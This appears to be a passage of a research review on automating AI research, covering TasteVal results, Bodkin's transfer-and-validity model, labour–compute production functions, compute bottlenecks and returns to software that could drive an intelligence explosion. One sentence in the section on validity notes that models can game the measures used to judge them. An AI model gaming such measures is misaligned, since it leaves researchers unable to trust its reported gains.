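TasteVal suggests that models already outperform experts, while Epoch's tests suggest that they can't yet do a researcher's job. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. TasteVal rewards steadily improving a score, which a researcher can do with known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality and found none with a component new to the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 further experiments from the best attempts.

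The human experts didn't invent anything in TasteVal. Of their submissions, 20 percent followed an existing recipe, 72 percent combined known components and 8 percent modified a known component. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not require it. TasteVal therefore can't show whether people are better inventors than models, and its results are compatible with Owen's.

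The standards also differ. A model does well in TasteVal if it beats the best of a few experts who have limited time and a single chip. In Owen's study it had to match a finished discovery, and at Epoch it had to produce work that an employer would accept. Whether work is acceptable greatly affects the division of labour, because a person still has to find and fix what is wrong with work that reaches 82 percent of the required standard, which may take them nearly as long as doing the task.

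Opus 5.5 is newer than the models that had never seen Owen's target, which could explain some of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Epoch's November test included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra and still found weak research judgement.

Another difference is how quickly a researcher learns whether an idea worked. Scoring in TasteVal typically takes less than ten minutes, while nothing comparable exists for a research article. To test the effect of this feedback, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four of their tasks, along with the data that models had used to check their progress. Efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54 for Claude Opus 5.0 and from 0.14 to 0.057 for the older Opus 4.5. The models were at a disadvantage in this comparison because the experts had been able to see their scores. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant.

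### Will people keep the judgements that are hard to check?

TasteVal gives models a score to improve, but someone has to decide which problems to work on and whether a better score matters outside the test. Ron Bodkin's *AI Takeoff* (2026) models AI progress around this distinction. In the model, researchers run small experiments, whose quality depends on the researchers' judgement. They then apply the best result at scale, where only part of the gain survives. Bodkin calls the surviving share "transfer". The gain measured at scale may still not improve what the company cares about, such as how useful the model is. He calls the link between the two "validity".

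Suppose a new method gains ten points in small experiments, 60 percent of that gain survives at scale, and half of what survives is useful in practice. The real gain is three points. If a company learned to predict perfectly what works at scale, it could raise the real gain to five points. To go further, it would need better validity, so that more of the measured gain is useful in practice.

Researchers get quick feedback on whether a result transfers to a larger scale, because a company can run the larger experiment and check. Whether a measure is valid is harder to learn, because models can game the measures and the real test comes from use. Bodkin also models researchers as dividing their time among implementation, judging experiments and overseeing agents. An hour that agents save on implementation therefore helps only as much as the judging or overseeing that researchers do instead.

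Bodkin takes his starting assumptions from the AI Futures Project's model, in which AI's research taste improves by three standard deviations per year of progress at the 2025 pace. A standard deviation here is the typical spread in taste among human researchers. He keeps that rate for transfer but assumes only half a standard deviation for validity.

His model then predicts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", or TED-AI, in February 2029. If judgement about validity improves as quickly as the rest of research taste, the date is June 2027. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes TED-AI as a system that could automate all white-collar work, which is more than automating AI research. Full automation of AI research would therefore probably come earlier in each case.

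The gap is only 20 months, although one skill improves six times more slowly. This is partly because Bodkin measures improvement per year of progress at the 2025 pace, not per calendar year, so the slower skill also improves faster when AI progress speeds up. If AI progress ran four times as fast as in 2025, judgement about validity would improve by two standard deviations in a calendar year.

That assumption may be too generous. Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that automating research and development isn't enough for superintelligence. Bodkin cites his view that in most fields outside coding, the necessary data will come only from using AI throughout the economy. Faster research at an AI company doesn't make customers and hospitals produce evidence four times as fast. If judgement about real value depends on such evidence, it will improve with calendar time rather than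 with the pace of research, and February 2029 could be too early.

Narayanan also expects people to keep a role. He thinks AI can take over any task that people understand well enough to specify, which leaves them the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He points to software engineering, where many companies now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

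Benjamin Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, responds to such arguments by distinguishing between being worse at something and improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to check. Because how easily a task can be checked is a matter of degree, he expects the usual training techniques to work on these tasks too, only more slowly. Todd concedes research taste may be improving more slowly than most skills, but thinks four more years of existing trends would probably make AI superhuman at many such tasks.

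The hidden-score experiment gives Todd some support. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.0, efficiency rose eightfold when the models could see their scores and about ninefold when they couldn't. Hiding the score made both models worse without noticeably slowing the improvement from one to the next. If efficiency doubles every three months, losing half of it sets the models back by only about three months. But even with the score hidden, the tasks still had a fixed goal and a correct score, and the models didn't have to judge whether the goal was worth pursuing.

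Evidence on that question is thinner and less favourable to AI. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature from no later than 2025, and compared them with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the human communities in broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. This is surprising if one expected people to keep the broad choices and AI to fill in the details. However, the test rewards resemblance to what people did, so a good idea that nobody pursued counts as a failure.

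Training models to judge research proposals is difficult partly because people disagree about them. For its TASTE benchmark, Anthropic asked experienced AI safety researchers to compare proposals and looked for cases where they agreed. Even so, it estimates that researchers agree with the benchmark's 92 answers only 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Such judgements would give a model a much noisier training signal than test scores.

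Todd therefore has the stronger case on experiments that serve a given goal, where models have improved quickly even without a visible score. Nobody has yet measured a trend that would settle the dispute over choosing goals and recognising real value. Even if Narayanan is right about people's role, it may not slow progress much. That depends on how many hours of human work each project still needs, which he doesn't estimate in his argument.

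Companies may also keep people involved by choice. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. Bodkin considers a version of his model in which researchers have extra work because the company requires human understanding and accountability.

Jaffe and Sherburn estimated how much a continuing human role could matter by adding TasteVal's recent trend to Cunningham and colleagues' economic model of when AI could speed up algorithmic progress on its own. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, progress sustains itself across most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the return to researcher quality. If a third of research spending still goes to people, progress sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. The calculation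 assumes that progress on single-chip tasks carries over to research at the largest scale.

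## The first speed-up from full automation

Once AI systems can do every research task, a company can multiply its research labour by running more copies of them, but its supply of chips doesn't immediately grow. OpenAI already expects its overall progress to grow more slowly than the amount of code its researchers write and the number of experiments they run, because research has many other bottlenecks. After full automation, the gap could be far wider, with hundreds of times more labour making software progress perhaps 5, 10 or 20 times faster.

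### Labour, compute and duplicated effort

Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought describes research with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields:

research input = (labour)<sup>α</sup> × (experiment compute)<sup>1−α</sup>

The exponent α (alpha) is the weight of labour and lies between 0 and 1. Greenblatt used this kind of formula with α = 0.55. Extra labour always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before.

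A second parameter, λ (lambda), is a penalty for the duplicated effort of working in parallel. Davidson and Houlden set λ at 0.6, which makes 30 researchers worth 30<sup>0.6</sup>, or about 7.7, who never overlap. With experiment compute fixed, the software speed-up is then

software speed-up = (number of copies per researcher)<sup>αλ</sup> × (thinking speed)<sup>α</sup>

In their example of 30 copies per researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, the copies multiply the speed of software progress by 30<sup>0.3</sup>, or about 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 5.5. Together, they multiply labour by 900 and make progress about 15 times faster.

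Faster thinking helps more than extra copies because a fast researcher works in sequence. Someone who thinks 30 times as fast does a month of reasoning in a day, and each step can build on the last. No work is duplicated, so the penalty for duplication doesn't apply.

| How a company gets 900 times the labour | Software speed-up |
|---|---|
| 900 copies per researcher at human speed | 7.7 |
| 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast | 15 |
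| One copy thinking 900 times as fast | 30 |

The formula probably overstates the benefit of speed because it ignores how long experiments take. If an AI system has to wait two days for a result, it gains little from designing the experiment in one minute instead of ten.

Both parameters are rough estimates. One way to check α is from company spending. If a company divides its research budget well, an extra dollar spent on researchers helps as much as an extra dollar spent on compute, and α equals labour's share of the budget. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses this relation and cites a 2024 estimate by Cottier and colleagues that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. With α at one third, the 900-fold increase in labour gives a speed-up of only 6. With α at 0.7, the highest value Greenblatt considered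 somewhat plausible, it gives 45. Halving λ to 0.3 with α at 0.5 gives 9.

### Other ways of estimating it

Davidson and Houlden compare the formula's answer with several others, including one from a survey that asked five AI researchers about the same 900-fold increase in labour. When asked directly how much faster AI as a whole would progress, the researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. If compute is fixed and software accounted for half of past progress, software would have to progress 10 times faster to produce that overall speed-up.

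The researchers also estimated the gain from each source separately, such as having fewer bugs or learning more from small experiments. These estimates implied a 14-fold speed-up overall, or 28-fold for software alone. That is almost three times as high as their first answers. The researchers may have overlooked some gains the first time, or counted some twice the second time.

If many more researchers share the same chips, each has less compute. In another survey, conducted for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, forecasters asked AI researchers how much more slowly they would progress with a tenth of their compute. The answer was about 40 percent. Ten researchers sharing one researcher's compute would then get six times as much done as one researcher using all of it, before any loss from duplicated work. With some further assumptions, the forecasters estimated a 21-fold software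 speed-up.

That answer implies an exponent on compute of about 0.22, compared with 0.5 in Davidson and Houlden's example. But it may understate how much compute matters to a whole company, because one researcher who is short of chips can still learn from colleagues' experiments, and there would be fewer of those if the whole company were short of chips.

AI 2027 also listed what abundant labour could do with fixed compute, such as running smaller experiments, setting better priorities, designing experiments better and wasting fewer runs. It estimated a speed-up of 5 from a superhuman coder and 417 from a superhuman researcher. The second figure is much larger because the superhuman researcher matches the best human researcher in ability, not just the average one. Davidson and Houlden's systems are closer to the superhuman coder.

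The last approach is a thought experiment by Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland in which a leading AI company has 30 times fewer researchers, who each think 30 times more slowly. If this would make the company's progress far slower, the opposite change, to more researchers who think faster, might make it far faster. Davidson and Houlden don't give a numerical estimate based on this approach.

| Method | Software speed-up |
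|---|---|
| Five researchers asked for the total | 10 |
| The same five asked source by source | 28 |
| Survey on working with a tenth of the compute | 21 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, superhuman coder | 5 |
| AI 2027's list of gains, superhuman researcher | 417 |
| Company with fewer and slower staff | Large, no figure |
| Formula with α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6 | 15 |
| Davidson and Houlden's own range | 2 to 32, median 8 |

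Their median is lower than every figure in the table except the one for a superhuman coder. They chose a cautious range because these methods don't account for the fact that weaker AI systems would by then have found many of the easier improvements.

They treat each doubling within the range as equally likely, so they give a 25 percent chance to each of four speed-up ranges: 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 and 16 to 32. With compute fixed, the median speed-up of 8 means that AI as a whole improves four times as fast as in 2020–2024, close to the factor of 5 that the surveyed researchers gave when asked directly.

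### The compute objection

All of this assumes that labour can always make up for missing compute, even if it does so less and less efficiently. Many critics doubt that, because researchers usually can't tell whether a machine learning method works until they have tried it, which takes compute. A million brilliant researchers with one chip might soon have nothing useful to do while they wait for experiments to finish.

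The CES function used earlier for research tasks can express this doubt. With labour and experiment compute as its two inputs, weighted equally, it becomes

research input = (½ × labour<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × compute<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

At ρ = 0 this is the same as Davidson and Houlden's formula with α = 0.5. If ρ is below zero and compute stays fixed, even unlimited labour cannot speed up progress more than 2<sup>−1/ρ</sup> times. Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1, so more of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements when σ is below 1, so the scarcer one limits output.

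The table applies the function to the same example and includes the penalty for parallel work, so 900 times the labour counts as 231 times. The ceilings come from Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), where Davidson discusses the objection at length.

| ρ | σ | Speed-up from 900 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
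| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.5 | 4 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.3 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 7.5 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 11 | about 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 15 | None |

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue that the ceiling is probably low. They think research needs both thought and experimental data, and that the two are to some degree complements. No good estimate of σ for AI research existed, so they used 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing. At this value, they say, an acceleration driven by software alone would fizzle out before efficiency had improved ten-fold. Davidson was unsure how they arrived at the ten-fold figure, but he calculates that a σ of 0.7 would limit software progress to about six times its present speed.

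They also point out that, among the software fields they have studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to four-fold a year. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but concede that it can't show whether more labour could replace experiments.

Erdil and Barnett's other evidence is that software libraries, laboratory equipment and AI coding tools have already automated a good deal of research without causing an explosion of discoveries. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because Amdahl's law also predicts modest gains until most of the work is automated. They call their own evidence low in quality and conclude that a runaway acceleration from software alone is unlikely but not impossible.

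Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, go further and leave labour out of their main model. In that model, software progress depends only on experiment compute, so full automation would bring no speed-up. They forecast METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the software tasks that AI completes half of the time. In their model, halving the growth rate of research compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's projections of its spending, they estimate that AI will complete month-long tasks in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the past trend suggests.

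Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly because it keeps the mathematics simple, and they call it contestable. Their experiments found that time horizons rise steadily with training compute within two families of models. This shows that training compute matters, but it doesn't test the assumption, because it doesn't measure how much researchers contribute. Past trends don't test it either. In an appendix, they add human labour to the model and get the same forecast as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. The two versions of the model could be told apart only if labour grew much faster than compute, as it would after full automation.

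### What AI companies' spending reveals

If labour and compute can replace each other, a company should shift its spending towards whichever becomes cheaper. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this idea to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 yearly observations in total, and measured how research compute per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

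The estimated σ was 2.58, which implies that labour and compute are strong substitutes. Compute had become much cheaper relative to labour, and companies responded by using so much more of it that its share of their spending rose.

But research on larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing the compute input with the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Chips became cheaper, but training runs grew so much that the price of each such experiment rose even relative to wages. Compute's rising share of spending therefore suggests that companies had no good alternative to these experiments. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour adds nothing without more experiments.

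With equal weights, the 900-fold increase in labour would produce a speed-up of nearly 80 times under the first estimate and no speed-up under the second. The same data can give either result, depending on whether research needs a certain amount of compute or a certain number of large experiments.

There are good reasons to doubt each estimate. For the first, σ drops to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only the years from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate the price of computing differently. They describe their checks as giving similar results throughout, but a value below 1 implies complements rather than substitutes, although the margin of error for 0.89 includes 1.

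The second estimate has a more basic problem, which is that Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute. They assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. A calculation that includes training compute can then account for nearly all of the changes in research compute without considering prices. The near-zero σ may therefore result more from this assumption than from how research works. They acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over time.

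The ratio of experiment compute to training compute is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by You (2025) that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. That would make experiment compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. Some of the difference may come from what each source counts as training, since many experiments are themselves training runs.

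Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive, and suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. That would be expensive, but varying AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. No company has published such an experiment, although AI labour is now easy to vary.

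### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson thinks evidence from manufacturing exaggerates the problem. A washing-machine factory can't do much with a thousand extra workers and no extra machines, but AI researchers with more time to think can run smaller experiments, choose them better, stop the unpromising ones early and catch bugs before they spoil a run.

These savings multiply. Suppose a company loses a fifth of its experiment compute to bugs, uses half of the rest on ideas that a more careful researcher would have rejected, and makes every experiment four times as large as it needs to be. Fixing all three problems would give it ten times as many useful experiments from the same chips. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible for this sort of reason, and doubts that the ceiling is below 30.

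There is some evidence that AI could choose experiments better than human experts do. In TasteVal, the best model needed less than half as much chip time as the best human expert to reach the same score. The evidence that AI could learn as much from smaller experiments is weaker. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the gain comes from inventions whose benefits grow with compute, small experiments will miss much of that benefit, however carefully AI thinks about them.

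A critic can also reply that a company can make each of these savings only once, after which its progress again depends on how many chips it has. Davidson answers that software progress keeps reducing the compute that experiments need, so a company can run more of them on the same chips. For example, if new methods halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can train twice as many such models.

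This doesn't help if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest training runs, because those runs use all the compute a company can spare, however efficient its methods are. But Davidson points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign of that. Growth in staff and in smaller experiments may have hidden some of the effect, so this is evidence against a very tight bottleneck but not against a moderate one.

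Davidson also doubts that economists' estimates apply to changes this large. In most studies, labour varies about two-fold relative to capital, while full automation would increase that ratio several hundred-fold. The studies also usually measure effects within about a year, before companies have found new ways to use the extra workers. Over longer periods, σ tends to be closer to 1, which the economist Charles Jones has explained by companies inventing methods that suit the new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that AI systems that think very quickly might do this in days or weeks. That seems optimistic, since a company would have to run experiments to test whether a new research method worked.

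The economic studies also measure the number of workers but not their skill. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers what would happen if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was that AI would progress six times as fast. If that is even roughly right, a ceiling of six on the effect of unlimited and far better labour is too low, because talent within the human range would already reach it.

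Greenblatt and Lifland's thought experiment is less help in this dispute than it first seems, because both sides predict a large slowdown. At ρ = −0.4, cutting a company's staff 30-fold and slowing each person down 30-fold would make progress about 53 times slower, while the opposite change would make it only 4.3 times faster. The critics need to explain why more labour should stop helping at about the amount companies have now, when it helped so much up to that point.

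Those who think researchers and compute are strong complements can point out that companies choose how much to spend on each, and still pay very high salaries for good researchers while those researchers ask for more chips. Both inputs must therefore be valuable at present, and a large increase in one alone would leave too little of the other. This argument is harder to reconcile with history. Experiment compute has grown far more than research staff since the early 2010s, so if the two were strong complements, companies should by now have more chips than their researchers can use. The argument fits this history only if the experiments that matter kept growing with the models. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ in whether they assume this.

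Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. With 900 times the labour, that gives a speed-up of 7.5 to 15. The median of 8 that he and Houlden chose is near the bottom of this range, so it already allows for a moderate shortage of compute, although they chose it for a different reason. A much lower median would require labour and compute to be nearly as hard to substitute for each other as in manufacturing, or labour to have a weight below one half.

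### Dividing compute among researchers, experiments, training and customers

So far, we have assumed that running the automated researchers uses no compute. In practice, they run on the same kind of chips as experiments, so a company that runs more of them has less compute for testing their ideas.

Suppose that a company divides a fixed amount of research compute between AI researchers and experiments, and that before automation all of it went to experiments. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, software progress is fastest when 37.5 percent of the compute runs AI researchers and 62.5 percent runs experiments. Experiments get the larger share because the penalty for parallel work reduces the benefit of extra copies. If that 37.5 percent runs the 30 fast copies per researcher in Davidson and Houlden's example, the speed-up is 12 instead of 15. If the company used 75 percent of its compute to run twice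 as many copies, the speed-up would fall to about 9.

Leading companies are moving compute towards AI labour very quickly. Cunningham and colleagues report that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, it said the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months, which amounts to doubling about once a month. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, finds a similar pace in the value of the agents' work at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The starting share of compute must have been tiny, but at this rate even a share of 1 percent would pass one third within about five months. The company would then have to slow the growth or give up a noticeable part of its experiments.

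The company could free up compute for experiments by cutting final training runs, but perhaps not very much. Epoch AI estimates that final runs account for a small part of research and development compute spending at OpenAI and at two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. It explains that a company at the frontier must spend heavily to find out which of many plausible ideas work at scale, while companies further behind can learn from the leaders. If final runs take 10 percent of compute and experiments take 90 percent, cancelling every final run would give experiments only 11 percent more compute. By the formula, that would speed up software progress by about 5 percent, but the company would produce no new models.

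*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how companies could publish audited figures on their use of compute. In its made-up example, capabilities research takes 64 percent, customers 19 percent, checks for misuse 4 percent and other research 4 percent, while 7 percent of the chips are idle. If this company stopped serving customers and moved their compute to capabilities research, it would have 30 percent more compute there for both AI researchers and experiments. Software progress would be about 23 percent faster, but the company would lose the revenue that pays for its chips.

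Actual figures on compute allocation are scarce. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes it among three measures that the company wants to share with the public, and gives a snapshot of the company's own allocation. Models of automated research mostly leave out how compute is divided between research, experiments and training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, lets a company choose how to assign labour and compute to research tasks, but leaves that division for later work.

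In a simulation built on the AI Futures Model, the pace of AI progress depends heavily on total compute. The simulation compares two companies that reach the same level of AI ability. One keeps its research and development compute constant from then on, while the other continues with a tenth as much for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs. In the median case, the second company takes about six times as long to reach the next milestone, with an 80 percent range of 3.5 to 8. Davidson and Houlden's formula gives a similar figure for software progress alone, which would be 6.3 times slower with a tenth of the compute for both AI researchers and experiments.

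The slowdown is close to ten-fold at first, because each day of training adds only a tenth as much as before. It then eases, because the company keeps finding methods that make later training more productive, and the search for these methods slows down less than ten-fold. The eventual slowdown depends on how quickly new discoveries get harder to make, and it stays near ten-fold if they get harder very quickly.

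The six-fold figure is sensitive to the current pace of software progress, which is poorly known, and to how much experiment compute matters, which was estimated from a poll of AI researchers. It also assumes that a company can keep improving its existing model without ever training a new one from scratch. A company that had to start over with a tenth of the compute would probably fall further behind.

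The result looks very different from the AI 2027 survey, in which researchers expected to be only 40 percent slower with a tenth of the compute. Those researchers were human, so the cut would have reduced their experiments but not their number. A company that has automated its research runs its researchers on the same compute as its experiments, so the same cut would also remove nine tenths of its researchers, unless it gave up even more experiments to keep them running.

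## When progress would be fastest

Progress may be fastest some time after AI research is fully automated. As automated researchers improve AI software, the company gains more research labour, but further improvements also get harder to find. If the extra labour outweighs the growing difficulty, progress keeps accelerating after full automation and is fastest some time later. Otherwise, progress is fastest at or near full automation and then slows.

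### Returns to software research

The parameter r shows which of the two effects is stronger. It is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A "doubling" of software means any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI on the same chips. Since better software also makes each copy more capable, anyone estimating r has to decide how many extra copies a given gain in ability is worth.

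The dividing line is r = 1 because cumulative effort includes all the work done so far. Suppose a company's AI researchers have done 100 units of work, and another 100 units double the software once. The company can now run twice as many researchers. The next doubling of cumulative effort takes 200 units, which twice as many researchers finish in the same time as the previous 100, so the pace stays constant. If the software had doubled 1.5 times, the company would have 2.8 times as many researchers, and they would finish the 200 units sooner.

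*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as an example of r above 1. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took about 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Larger populations grew more food and also had more ideas about how to grow it.

### From one doubling to the next

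Davidson and Houlden's paper for Forethought turns this into a rule for how long each doubling of software takes:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2<sup>p(1/r − 1)</sup>

Here p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up progress, and equals αλ in the formula for the first speed-up. The values used there give p = 0.3, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress 23 percent faster.

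At r = 2.5, each doubling of software also makes further improvements harder to find, which slows progress by about 8 percent. Overall, progress still becomes 13 percent faster with each doubling, so each doubling takes 88 percent as long as the one before. Davidson and Houlden assume that software doubled every three months before automation. If full automation makes progress eight times as fast, the first doubling takes about 11 days. After five to six doublings, or about seven weeks, the pace has doubled to 16 times what it was before automation.

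The next doubling of the pace would take half as long, and the one after that a quarter as long. Without a limit, the pace would become infinite after about 14 weeks, so some limit has to stop the acceleration before then.

If r is below 1, progress slows under the same rule. At r = 0.6, each doubling takes 15 percent longer than the last. The pace halves after five doublings, or about 11 weeks, and returns to its pre-automation level after about 18 months. Software would still have doubled 15 times by then, which would have taken nearly four years at the old pace.

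| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Pace without a ceiling | Greatest pace with a ceiling 88 doublings away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 115% | Halves in 11 weeks | At full automation |
| 1 | 100% | Stays constant | At full automation |
| 1.2 | 97% | Doubles in 24 weeks | 1.3 times the starting pace, after about 5 months |
| 2.5 | 88% | Doubles in 7 weeks | About 75 times the starting pace, after about 3.5 months |

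The table uses p = 0.3 and a first doubling of 11 days throughout. When r is slightly above 1, acceleration would be hard to notice at first, because at r = 1.2 software has to double 20 times before the pace doubles. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold. It also concludes that AI development could cross the threshold before any acceleration became visible, and that progress can be rapid below it.

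### The limits of software

Software must have a ceiling, because no algorithm will ever run an expert-level AI on a pocket calculator. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls by the same amount each time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. Progress accelerates while r is above 1, is fastest as r passes 1, and then slows down.

The last column of the table adds such a ceiling, 11 years of AI progress away, which is the middle of Davidson and Houlden's range. They attribute half of past AI progress to software, so 11 years of AI progress equals 22 years of software progress, or 88 doublings.

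If r starts at their median of 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance. The pace peaks about five months after full automation at around 11 times its 2020–2024 level, up from 8 times at the start, and returns to its starting level after about nine months. On median assumptions, the peak is only a third higher than the initial pace, so most of the increase over the 2020–2024 level comes from automation itself.

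Davidson and Houlden estimate how far away the ceiling is by comparing AI training with human learning. They suppose that training the first system capable of full automation takes 10<sup>28</sup> operations, while a person's brain performs about 10<sup>24</sup> in a lifetime of learning. Matching human learning would therefore make training 10,000 times as efficient, with an uncertainty range of 100 to a million times.

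Davidson and Houlden think that training could then become 10<sup>4</sup> to 10<sup>10</sup> times as efficient as human learning. People see little data for the size of their brains, spend only part of their time learning skills relevant to AI research, and often learn from poor explanations. The brain also evolved within physical constraints that software doesn't share. Their list of possible gains originally reached 10<sup>14</sup>, but they lowered the upper end because it seemed extreme and because they might have counted some gains twice.

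Together, these estimates imply that training could still become between 10<sup>6</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> times as efficient. Davidson and Houlden convert this into 6 to 16 years of AI progress by assuming that effective compute has recently grown ten-fold a year. Epoch AI's more recent estimates, five-fold a year for compute and ten-fold for software, imply 50-fold growth. At that rate, the middle of the range would equal about 6.5 years of progress instead of 11.

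Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that this is largely guesswork. The gains would be far larger than any on record; the largest they cite is a 100-fold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model like GPT-2. The steady fall in r is also an assumption. Returns could worsen much earlier if further gains required enormous experiments, or they could hold up until software was close to the ceiling.

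### The time it takes to go round the loop

The result for r = 2.5 shows another weakness of the rule. When progress was fastest, software would double in less than four hours, but many experiments take longer than that to produce a result.

Ord (2026), a researcher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that models of this kind neglect the generation time, the time it takes to go round the feedback loop once. An AI system has to find an improvement and put it into use before the improvement can help find the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone picking up sound from a nearby speaker, where the volume rises in steps because the sound takes time to travel from the speaker back to the microphone.

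Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every loop takes at least a day, a year contains at most 365 loops, so that year's total gain is finite however much each loop adds. Progress could still accelerate under this limit if each loop brought a larger percentage gain than the last.

Ord thinks it plausible that each loop would instead produce the same percentage gain. Progress would then accelerate while AI shortened the loop, continue at a fast but steady rate once the loop could get no shorter, and slow down near the ceiling. The peak rate would last for a while rather than being a brief spike, and it would depend on the shortest possible loop. Some loops, such as improving the code around a model, take seconds, but Ord expects their gains to run out quickly unless the model also improves.

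### Where the estimate of r comes from

Davidson and Houlden start with data on computer vision, which they consider the best available. Epoch AI found that each time the number of researchers in that field doubled, the efficiency of training image-recognition models doubled about 1.4 times. They then adjust this figure in five ways.

| Step | r after the step | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 | Data on researchers and efficiency |
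| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Post-training improves too | 4 | Judgement |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 | Comparison of two efficiency estimates |
| Earlier progress uses up some of the returns | 1.2 | Guess at the distance to the ceiling |

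The first adjustment is the largest. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a more capable model with the same compute, which may be worth more than running twice as many copies of the old one. Small machine learning experiments suggested that the more capable model was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, and studies of human productivity suggested about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden settled on 2.

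Davidson and Houlden reduce r from 3 to 1.7 to exclude methods that researchers found only because they had larger computers. OpenAI measured progress towards a fixed level of ability, which excludes such gains, and found that efficiency doubled every 16 months, compared with 9 months in Epoch AI's analysis. Davidson and Houlden therefore multiply r by 9/16.

With only the upward adjustments, r would be about 4, and with only the downward ones it would be about 0.4. Their simulations use almost the same range, 0.4 to 3.6. They treat each doubling within that range as equally likely, which gives a roughly 60 percent chance of further acceleration. That figure reflects their judgement about the adjustments at least as much as the computer vision data.

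Data from other kinds of software support different conclusions. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates of 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for problem solvers. They estimate about a 50 percent chance that the software loop alone would accelerate.

More recent estimates of r are a little higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Ho and Whitfill that gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. But for two of the three, the 90 percent interval includes values below 1. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting people who had published papers in each subfield, which could bias the estimates in either direction if neighbouring fields also contributed and grew at a different rate.

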